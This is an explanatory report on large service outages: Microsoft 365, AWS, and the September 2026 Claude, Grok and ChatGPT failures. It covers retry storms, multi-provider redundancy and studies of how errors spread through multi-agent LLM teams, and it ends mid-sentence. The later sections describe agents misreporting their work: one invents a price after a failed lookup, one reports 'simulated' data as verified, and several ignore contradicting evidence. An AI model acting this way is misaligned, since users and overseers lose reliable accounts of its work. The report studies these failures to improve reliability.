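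Lamanna explained that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not promptly reverse a defect that was several months old. Engineers had to find the faulty code and then write an update that restored the earlier version. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. The engineers worked through groups of servers, sometimes covering more than half of a region's capacity at once. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the disruption began, they had reversed the July change on part of the gateway.

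The second gateway helped only some services. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps moved off the failing gateway, where Teams had joined Exchange Online and added to the load. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online, the email service, could not move because of its scale.

Something similar had happened in a smaller outage on 22 January 2026. Additional traffic imbalances during recovery prolonged the problem for part of the infrastructure, according to messages from Microsoft that the email company BlueTie reposted in *Microsoft 365 issues* (2026).

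### What Microsoft knew during the outage

Microsoft's first public messages blamed "elevated load" in several regions. The company later said that traffic had not risen and that too many servers were unavailable. El Cronista dates this finding to 19:20 UTC, three hours after the disruption began. The initial mistake was understandable because each working server did have more to do, and those servers alone did not show whether users were sending more requests or other servers had stopped handling their share.

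The engineers also had trouble putting their evidence together, even though all the teams worked for one company. According to internal memos described in stol.it's *Nach IT-Störung*, they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in eleven Teams chats, and the diagnostic data was scattered across several internal systems. One manager called the outage the most serious incident in Exchange Online's history.

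Microsoft now aims to resolve global outages within an hour. It also wants urgent fixes to reach all its servers within an hour, after an important fix in another incident took five to six days. Faster distribution would have shortened the repair in November once engineers had a working update. But the July defect was part of a fix, and faster distribution could also spread a bad fix worldwide within an hour. The other planned changes that Windows Central describes are more directly relevant to the cascade: smaller failure zones, separate partitions of gateway capacity, and a different response when Teams traffic has to move.

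### Metastable failure

In a metastable failure, an overload sustains itself after its trigger has passed. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for such failures, based on years of experience running large systems. Engineers already knew many of them under other names, such as retry storms and death spirals. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research had long dealt with similar problems.

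Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) describe the framework's three states in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable state. In the metastable state, it does very little useful work, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded even after the trigger is gone.

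Operators often choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. A system with spare capacity can also be vulnerable. Charapko (2024), a co-author of the 2021 paper, gives the hypothetical example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750.

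Retries are the most common sustaining effect. When an occasional request fails, sending it again usually works, so retries normally reduce the errors users see. But Brooker notes that they can turn a small outage into a retry storm, in which repeated requests keep a service overloaded.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. A client that got no answer within five seconds tried again, up to five times. They raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation, although the new traffic was only half its capacity.

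The reason is the length of the queue, which could hold 150 requests. At 10 a second, a request at the back of a full queue waits 15 seconds, but its sender gives up after five. The server therefore spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for any more. Each original request can produce up to six attempts, so 5 new requests a second can become

5 × (1 + 5) = 30 requests a second

or three times what the server can handle. When Isaacs and colleagues reduced the queue limit to 35, the wait in a full queue fell to about 3.5 seconds, within the clients' patience, and the server recovered. A longer queue looks like a precaution against turning requests away, but in this system it made recovery impossible under normal traffic.

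Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that earlier researchers focused too much on the symptoms of overload, and that the cause is a cycle in which components disturb one another as each tries to restore normal service. In their model of a retry storm, a server can handle 35 requests in each time step and receives 30, and clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog grows without limit, because the server spends part of its capacity acknowledging repeats of requests it has already served while original requests wait. Clients resend to get an answer and the server works through its queue in order, and neither rule does harm until the surge makes them interact.

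Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found metastable failures that did not look like overload. At a large gaming platform, for example, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Their definition of metastable failure is therefore broader than the older one, but Microsoft's outage fits both because it was an overload.

An outage is metastable in the strict sense if it continues after its triggers have passed. Two of the triggers passed during Microsoft's outage. Teams moved to another gateway early on, and the US daytime peak ended, but the restored servers kept failing when the waiting traffic reached them. The same software had handled ordinary traffic for more than three months, so a self-sustaining overload is the best explanation for the length of the outage. The case is less clear than a simulation because the defect was still on the servers and Microsoft was still short of capacity.

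Metastable failures are uncommon but serious. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages lasted from 1.5 to more than 73 hours, most often between 4 and 10, and in over 55% of cases engineers recovered by directly reducing the load. In a longer conference paper, they attributed at least 4 of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages in a decade to metastable failure. Public reports often omit the details needed to recognise a sustaining effect, so they had to use their judgement to identify these failures. They also could not count failures that companies never described in public.

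### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations, had an outage in October 2025. Its original fault and later overload are easier to separate than those in Microsoft's outage. Like Microsoft's, it began with a hidden defect in automated software, and AI played no part in the cause that Amazon identified. AWS gives its own account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

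Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service, and find it by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. In AWS's northern Virginia region, one program regularly wrote plans for where DynamoDB traffic should go. Three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, carried out those plans. AWS ran three so that the others could continue if one failed.

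Late on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster Enactor then deleted the plan that had just come back into use during its routine clean-up of old plans. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region with an empty DNS record, and no Enactor could repair it.

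Engineers restored the record by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the trouble began, but the outage continued until 2:20 that afternoon. During the first few hours, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost many of its leases, which are time-limited records of the servers it controls. AWS could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that many attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue, a condition AWS called "congestive collapse".

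AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines in the management system, which emptied their queues. The system had renewed all its leases by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the engineers fixed the original fault. The lease system is therefore a clearer example of metastable failure than Microsoft's gateway.

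The backlog then delayed the system that sent network settings to newly started virtual machines. Health checks began to test new machines before their settings had arrived, so they sometimes failed machines that had nothing wrong with them. The checks alternated between failure and success, and the extra work slowed down the checking system. Its delays set off automatic failovers that took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failovers.

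When servers appeared to fail, AWS's health checks and Microsoft's traffic management both gave the remaining servers more work. This is the right response when one server fails for a reason that doesn't affect the others. It becomes dangerous when servers are failing from overload, or when the check is wrong about which ones have failed.

### Hospitals, councils and AI connectors

The Microsoft outage affected many people besides those who could not read their email. *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (Varghese, Mehraj and Kalia, 2026) reports that complaints about Outlook on Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of problems, peaked at 138,058 at about 1 p.m. in New York. The number of affected users was certainly far higher than the number of complaints.

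In England, the National Health Service turned to other IT systems or paper records. According to Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*, a union leader said staff taking emergency calls could not refer patients' details in the normal way, which was creating a large backlog, although life-threatening call-outs appeared unaffected. IBTimes Australia reported that some operations were cancelled and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. Hospitals in Toronto also lost email but said patient care was not affected, according to HeadTopics' *Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

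Some services failed because they depended on email. Worcestershire County Council in England runs online portals for adult and children's social care. The portals send users an email to confirm who they are, so without email nobody could log in, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026). A sheriff's office in Colorado had to ask people to post bail in person because its online payments relied on Outlook notifications. Each organisation might well have listed its care portal or payment system as critical software but overlooked the email service behind it.

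The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Any such estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much of the delayed work people later caught up on.

The outage also affected connectors that let two AI providers' assistants read a user's Microsoft 365 mail, calendar and files. Anthropic reported errors and slow responses on its status page from 17:52 UTC, about an hour and a half after the main disruption began, and warned that new connections might fail, according to Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update*. OpenAI reported similar trouble with its own connector. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that Anthropic's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests. Even with a working language model, an assistant could not do its task if it could not reach the user's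 mailbox. Anthropic's Claude also had login problems on 13 November, which Mint treats as a separate incident.

### AI agents that keep retrying

Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and according to El Cronista, the final report also ruled out AI tools as a cause. The published accounts don't contradict this. The gateway defect was in conventional software, and conventional software also redirected the traffic.

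The outage is still relevant to AI agents because they can add to the load on a recovering service. A person who cannot open a mailbox may phone someone or try again after lunch. An agent instructed to finish a task may retry within seconds and continue through the night, as the outside mail servers did with undelivered messages. It may also look for the same information in another place, such as shared files instead of email, with no way of knowing that both requests pass through the same gateway.

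Retries can multiply when several layers of software make them independently. Suppose an agent tries a failed tool three times, the tool makes three attempts each time, and the software library beneath it makes three attempts for each of those. One request can then reach the failing service 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. If agents normally send 5% of a service's requests, and everyone else sends each request only once, the total during an outage could reach

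0.95 + 0.05 × 27 = 2.3 times normal traffic

A service that usually runs at 70% of capacity would then face a load of 161%, even with every server working. These assumptions are deliberately simple. Developers can prevent much of this overload by limiting retries. The service's operator can refuse some requests from other organisations' agents, but it cannot set the retry limits inside them.

No one appears to have published measurements of how much retry traffic AI agents send during real outages. The closest evidence comes from Isaacs and colleagues, who list an outage at OpenAI among recent examples of metastable failure. This shows that an AI provider's systems can fail this way, but not that agents' retries were responsible. Providers and cloud companies could measure this traffic from their own request logs, if the logs distinguish agents from people and retries from new requests.

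## The morning Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed together: 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three competing AI services failed within about 80 minutes of one another. Claude, from Anthropic, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, began returning errors around 6:30 a.m. Pacific time (13:30 UTC). OpenAI's ChatGPT followed at 7:43, and all three were working again soon after 10.

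Microsoft and AWS published long accounts of their outages. The three AI companies each gave a sentence or two, and none appears to have published a fuller explanation since. Outsiders have had to rely on status pages, brief statements and what they knew about a lease between two of the companies.

### The timeline

Most of the times below come from copies of Anthropic's and OpenAI's status posts kept by Pulsetic, a monitoring service (*Claude Status · History · Incident #6939*, 2026; *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED when the company's fault began and ended. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI's own record shows an outage of 3 hours and 37 minutes for Grok, the longest of the three.

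| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic begins to report errors on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 6:41 | Anthropic posts that it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | OpenAI's fault begins, according to its spokesperson |
| 7:58 | OpenAI publishes its first status post |
| 8:17 | OpenAI's fix is in place, according to its spokesperson |
| 8:25 | Anthropic reports that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have errors |
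| 8:50 | OpenAI posts that it has applied a mitigation |
| 9:16 | Errors on Claude end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:07 | Grok's outage ends |

Published start times for the outages conflict. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* puts Claude's start at 6:41, but that is the time of Anthropic's second post. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* puts ChatGPT's at 7:58, the time of OpenAI's first post. Outages usually start before a company posts about them. International Business Times also reports that user complaints about all the services rose within roughly the same half-hour. Failures within half an hour suggest a single event, while a gap of about 80 minutes leaves time for one failure to cause another.

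The reported end times also conflict. Ticong calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the time from 7:43 to 9:16. If OpenAI's fix worked at 8:17, as its spokesperson said, the overlap was 34 minutes. The longer figure fits OpenAI's status posts better. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors.

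### Three short explanations

SpaceXAI was the most specific about where its fault lay, blaming an outage at its "Memphis compute center". It apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. Musk said only that the company was taking action to prevent a repeat.

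Anthropic described an "infrastructure issue" without identifying any outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic declined to comment further to WIRED.

OpenAI blamed a routing error, meaning that requests went to the wrong place or nowhere at all. Such an error can arise entirely within one company. In June 2025 a badly configured rule sent much of the traffic for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces to the wrong internal service for 13 minutes, and most of those requests failed, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). Suppliers can also disrupt traffic. OpenAI (2026) traced errors on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against attack traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. The phrase "routing error" therefore does not establish who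 was at fault, although OpenAI was willing to attribute the July errors to a supplier.

### A data centre leased from a competitor

SpaceXAI's apology to its partners drew attention to Anthropic, which rents computers from SpaceXAI in Memphis. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, estimates that the site has 340 megawatts of power available for its computers and assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June.

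Customers could read that Anthropic had leased the building, but not which Claude models ran there or how much of Anthropic's capacity would remain if the building failed. An organisation that kept Grok as a backup for Claude could easily have assumed that the two competitors ran on separate equipment.

The two companies' dealings have since grown. Anthropic's IPO filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), describes several agreements with SpaceXAI made between May and October. They commit Anthropic to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic also has large contracts with other suppliers, including one with Amazon for at least $110 billion over about ten years, so losing one site would not necessarily stop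 every Claude model.

The lease alone does not prove that Claude and Grok shared a building. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says SpaceXAI had moved Grok to two newer data centres, Colossus 2 and 3. But the article is mainly about training new models, and SpaceXAI may have used other machines to answer users' questions. If one fault stopped both chatbots, then some of Grok's work still ran at Colossus 1, Anthropic was renting space elsewhere in Memphis, or the sites shared something, such as a network connection or control software. SpaceXAI has not said which "compute center" failed.

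### How often AI services fail

The timing on 3 September is weaker evidence of a link if these services often fail anyway. The broadest figures come from Ookla, which runs the complaint-tracking site Downdetector and studied US user reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that major disruption days on leading AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Microsoft's Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

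Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when reports exceeded ten times the service's normal daily volume. The figures therefore do not show that Claude was down for 39 days, or that it was about twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. The threshold is 1,000 reports for a service that normally gets 100 a day, and 50,000 for one that normally gets 5,000. A ten-minute failure at a busy hour can count as much as one that lasts all day. Rapid growth in users can also add disruption days without any change in reliability, if Ookla's baseline dates from when the service was smaller.

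User reports also depend on where people go to complain. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, the most in over a year. But Pulsetic's count peaked at 11 an hour for OpenAI and 185 an hour for Claude, which would suggest that Claude had a much bigger problem. Users also complained about Google's Gemini that morning, and some news reports included it among the failures. Google never confirmed a general outage, however, and the only related fault that International Business Times found on Google's status pages concerned newly created access keys for developers.

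Status pages give a second, narrower measure. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports 3 hours and 45 minutes of Claude errors on 16 July. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6384* (2026) lists an incident of 1 hour and 34 minutes on 13 August, and its *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) lists 2 hours and 46 minutes of errors on 24 August. With the 3 September incident, the total is about 11 hours in 50 days, or 0.9% of the time. Many requests still succeeded during those hours, so the true loss of service was smaller.

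International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok* lists four other OpenAI incidents between 1 September and the early hours of 3 September, and cites a tracking service that had logged 192 ChatGPT incidents since October 2025.

These rates make it possible to check, roughly, whether chance could explain the overlap. Suppose that a Claude failure begins on 39 days out of every 90, at a random time of day. The probability that one begins within seven minutes of a given Grok outage, before or after, is

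(39/90) × (14/1,440) ≈ 0.4%

or about one in 240. Failures probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes. If they all began within the same eight hours, the figure would rise to about one in 80. Nobody makes such a calculation until a coincidence has caught their eye, so it overstates the surprise. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for Claude and Grok.

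ChatGPT's failure is harder to judge. With 192 incidents in about eleven months, the chance that one would begin during Grok's outage was about 8%, so the overlap alone is unremarkable. If we count only failures that draw this many complaints, and assume they happen once a year, the chance falls to about one in 2,400. ChatGPT's failure falls between these cases, since Pulsetic lists its official severity as "minor" and people who had already lost access to Claude or Grok may have been quicker to complain.

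### A shared cloud, a shared building or a rush of users

People first suspected the large cloud and network companies that many AI services use. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* also found no reported downtime at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. CircleID notes that Microsoft's public dashboard showed no broad problem, though public dashboards can miss a fault that affects only a few customers. The timing also counts against this explanation, because a shared network failure would more likely have hit ChatGPT at 6:30 with the others. But the delay is not conclusive, since some effects of the October 2025 AWS outage took hours to appear.

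A shared data centre explains more of the evidence, but only for Claude and Grok. Their problems began seven minutes apart, SpaceXAI said its outage had affected companies that rent its computers, and Anthropic was its best-known tenant. Anthropic's list of affected models left out Sonnet 5, as one would expect if the company had lost only some of its machines, though WIRED noticed brief trouble with Sonnet 5 later that morning. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok, and Anthropic could have sped up its recovery by moving work to other suppliers' sites.

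IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) also mentions "529 Overloaded" errors, which would suggest that Anthropic was short of capacity. But this detail comes from an automatically generated summary and does not appear in the status posts that IsDown copied. Each piece of evidence is also compatible with a fault inside Anthropic. The most likely explanation is a common-cause failure in Memphis that took down both chatbots, but neither company has confirmed it.

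Some users on X proposed a cascade instead, in which people who could not reach Claude or Grok turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, and something similar may have happened before. In June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down on the same morning. Perplexity displayed an over-capacity message, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed this to a surge in requests.

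OpenAI's account of September suggests that a surge of displaced users was not the cause. Its spokesperson said that engineers had a working fix at 8:17, an hour before Claude's problems ended and nearly two hours before Grok's did. A surge from those services should have lasted as long as their outages, so fixing a routing error would not have ended it. OpenAI's incident also affected ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, but the published lists do not mention the programming interface that other companies' software would use for automatic failover, so any surge probably came from people switching apps.

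The size of such a surge would depend on the services' relative traffic. If Claude and Grok together normally received a quarter as many requests as ChatGPT (an invented figure), and half of their users switched, ChatGPT's traffic would rise by 12.5%. A service with ordinary spare capacity should handle that. But both explanations could be true, because extra traffic can trigger an automatic routing change, as happened in Microsoft's outage two months later. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing its request counts for 6 to 8 a.m., since normal traffic until 7:43 would mean that users switching to ChatGPT did not cause the failure.

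The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, at first called the outages a cascade but later withdrew the claim. The evidence favours a shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages and, less strongly, a separate fault at OpenAI for ChatGPT's.

### Cursor and the users of several providers

Cursor, an AI coding tool that runs on models from several providers, had problems the same morning. It blamed them on the trouble at Grok and Claude, International Business Times reported. This is a clearer case of one service's failure causing another's than anything that happened among the three chatbots, because Cursor identified the services responsible.

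Buying from several providers can make a product more or less reliable, depending on how it uses them. Suppose a tool has three providers, each available 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent. If any one of them can do the whole job, the tool has no working model for about four seconds a year. If instead one provider's model plans a change to a program, another's writes it and the third's checks it, the tool works only when all three do, and it is down for about 131 hours a year.

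Many products fall between these extremes. A programmer may have chosen a model because it suits the task, and instructions written for one model may work badly on another. Ticong points out that software built for one provider's interface cannot switch to another automatically unless someone has set up failover in advance. She suggests testing this on an ordinary day by removing the main model and checking that staff can finish the same task without new permissions or help from engineers.

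Organisations with no such arrangement could do little but wait. In a notice about an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa linked its staff and students to the providers' status pages and suggested using other tools for critical work. It also advised them to try again in a few moments, which is sensible for one person but adds to the load on a recovering service when everyone does it.

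### What a second provider is worth

Suppose an organisation has a main provider and a backup, each available 99.5% of the time. Each is then down for about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours

or about 13 minutes a year. Now let s be the share of each provider's downtime that comes from a cause common to both. The fraction of the year in which both are down is approximately

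0.005s + (0.005 × (1 − s))²

where the first term is the common failures and the second is separate failures that happen to overlap.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 20% | 8 hours 54 minutes |
| 100% | 43 hours 48 minutes |

If a fifth of the downtime has a common cause, the organisation loses both providers for about 9 hours a year, some 40 times as long as it would if their failures were independent. The backup is still available 99.5% of the time overall, but only about 80% of the time when the main provider is down.

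The second provider is still well worth having, since it cuts the organisation's downtime from 44 hours a year to 9. The value of a third depends on where it runs. A third provider exposed to the same common cause cuts downtime by only about 8 more minutes a year, while with one that is independent of the other two, all three are down together for less than 3 minutes a year.

Slow switching can cause more downtime than a shared data centre. If each outage lasts three hours and staff need an hour to move their work, they are still without service for a third of the main provider's downtime, or nearly 15 hours a year, even if the backup never fails. The formula also leaves out any extra load on the backup when other organisations switch to it at the same time.

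To use the formula, an organisation needs to know the common share, s, but the providers have not published the information needed to calculate it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge their exposure when several providers fail together and nobody establishes why. It would help if each provider disclosed what it depends on. Without that, an organisation would have to estimate s from records of past outages. If s is a fifth and each outage lasts three hours, there are only about three joint failures a year, so it would take several years of records to estimate s with any confidence. By then the providers may well have signed leases for other data centres, which could change s.

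## Experiments on how errors spread among AI agents

The failures of 3 September were visible within minutes. When a model is down, the software that called it receives an error code or no reply, and can try again, switch to a backup or alert an engineer. But if a running model returns a false statement, the software receives an ordinary reply, logs the call as a success and passes the text to the next agent.

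Researchers have studied silent errors mainly in small teams of agents that they built. They examine failed runs, or plant errors and track how they spread. Other experiments measure how often different models make the same mistake, which determines how much evidence a second model's agreement provides.

### How a wrong output becomes a trusted input

Suppose a company uses three agents to buy parts. The first looks up prices, the second draws up a budget and the third places orders. The first agent cannot open a supplier's web page, so it fills in a plausible price of $40 for a part that costs $400. The second agent receives the price but not the record of the failed page load, so it cannot tell whether the price was looked up or made up. It multiplies the price by the quantity and puts the total in a budget, which is all the third agent receives.

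Each handoff between agents removes evidence that something went wrong. It also makes a wrong figure look better supported, because more than one agent has now used it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an error that "gains authority each time an agent relays it." *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that runs with wrong results often finish without a clear error signal, so it is hard to tell afterwards which agent was responsible.

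Even an outage can turn into a silent error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files. In 26 runs, the coordinating agent crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected one of its requests. In 25 of those, the surrounding software still printed a final answer, although no agent had produced one. The people who had labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25.

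### What the records of failed runs contain

The best-known classification of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that their dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the design or the task description, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an earlier version, which covered 150 tasks on five frameworks, clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problems.

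These types describe what a failure looks like and may reveal little about where it began. Wang and colleagues found five kinds of origin among 44 failed runs they had labeled "incorrect verification", including wrong decisions, invented facts and garbled handoffs. A checker would need the source to catch an invented fact, and the user's original request to catch a garbled handoff.

Wang and colleagues traced errors through the records of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, drawn from two public collections. Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading the full record of each one. Errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before they surfaced was two-thirds of the run's length. In ten cases, the error started when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team answered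 the wrong question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

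In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team changed its next action but kept the underlying false assumption, so the problem came back in another form.

This result sounds worse than it is, because the sample contains only failed runs. It excludes teams that caught an error and went on to succeed, so it cannot show how often teams correct themselves. People have also not fully checked the annotations. In 88 of the runs, however, people had already marked the decisive mistake, and Claude placed the error's origin within one step of that mark 59% of the time.

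### Planting an error and following it

To measure the effect of an error, researchers can run the same task twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. In November 2026, Yu, Lu and colleagues did this with three open-weight Qwen models in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They arranged the agents in six ways, including a sequence, a debate and a parallel vote, and gave them questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles.

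When Yu and colleagues put a factual error in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the error to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, so the rest of the team could usually compensate for it.

One reason for the difference is that an error can weaken each time an agent passes it on. Suppose each agent passes on half of any error in its input. An error that enters at the start of a chain of three agents is down to an eighth of its original strength at the end. If all three agents read the false document directly, the last one passes on half of the error from its own reading, plus whatever arrives from the other two. Yu and colleagues built a more detailed version of this model by measuring how each agent's output changed when its input did, then combining the measurements along the links. Its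 ranking of set-ups by their sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the agents in between.

The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every arrangement without planted errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the false input. The arrangement made a large difference for the oldest of the three models. Planted errors reduced its accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a densely connected mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

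### How the arrangement of a team changes the result

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of agent arrangements. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that were current in 2025. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

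| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks solved | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents exchange messages and debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
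| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 in the last column is an estimate, based on the tokens used in each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so failures were only 1.18 times as common. For the other three arrangements, the failure ratio was close to 1. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the general range at 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification figure had no statistically significant effect of its own on success once their analysis accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

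The independent arrangement also had an unusually weak design. Its agents did not vote, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them, so the arrangement had no way to catch errors.

Central checking reduced some kinds of error. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to check. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than single agents. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions. Agents working alone left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%.

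But fewer factual errors did not always mean more finished tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents solved 34.9%. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, centralised teams solved 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. Making an item in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the teams divided these steps among several agents and used much of their token budget on messages about them. Checking therefore helps most when a task splits into parts that agents can do separately, and when the benefit of catching errors outweighs the tokens used on messages.

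A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a planted error much as epidemiologists model an infection:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) lists how strongly the error affects each agent at step t, and A records which agents read one another's messages. Agents adopt errors from their neighbours at rate β and drop them at rate δ. The identity matrix I carries each agent's present state forward. The error grows at first if β × λ is greater than δ, where λ, the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how densely the agents are connected. If five agents all read one another, λ is 4, so an error spreads unless agents drop errors more than four times as fast as they adopt them. With one coordinator and four other agents, λ is only 2.

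In the experiments, errors quickly spread throughout teams with a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. This is probably because a hub's message reaches every other agent in one step, and those agents may have no other source to compare it with.

The two studies are compatible if the coordinators did different jobs. A coordinator that checks incoming results against the evidence can filter out errors, while one that mainly summarises and forwards results spreads any errors they contain. In either case, the team depends heavily on the coordinator's accuracy.

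### The arithmetic of a majority vote

One common safeguard is to ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

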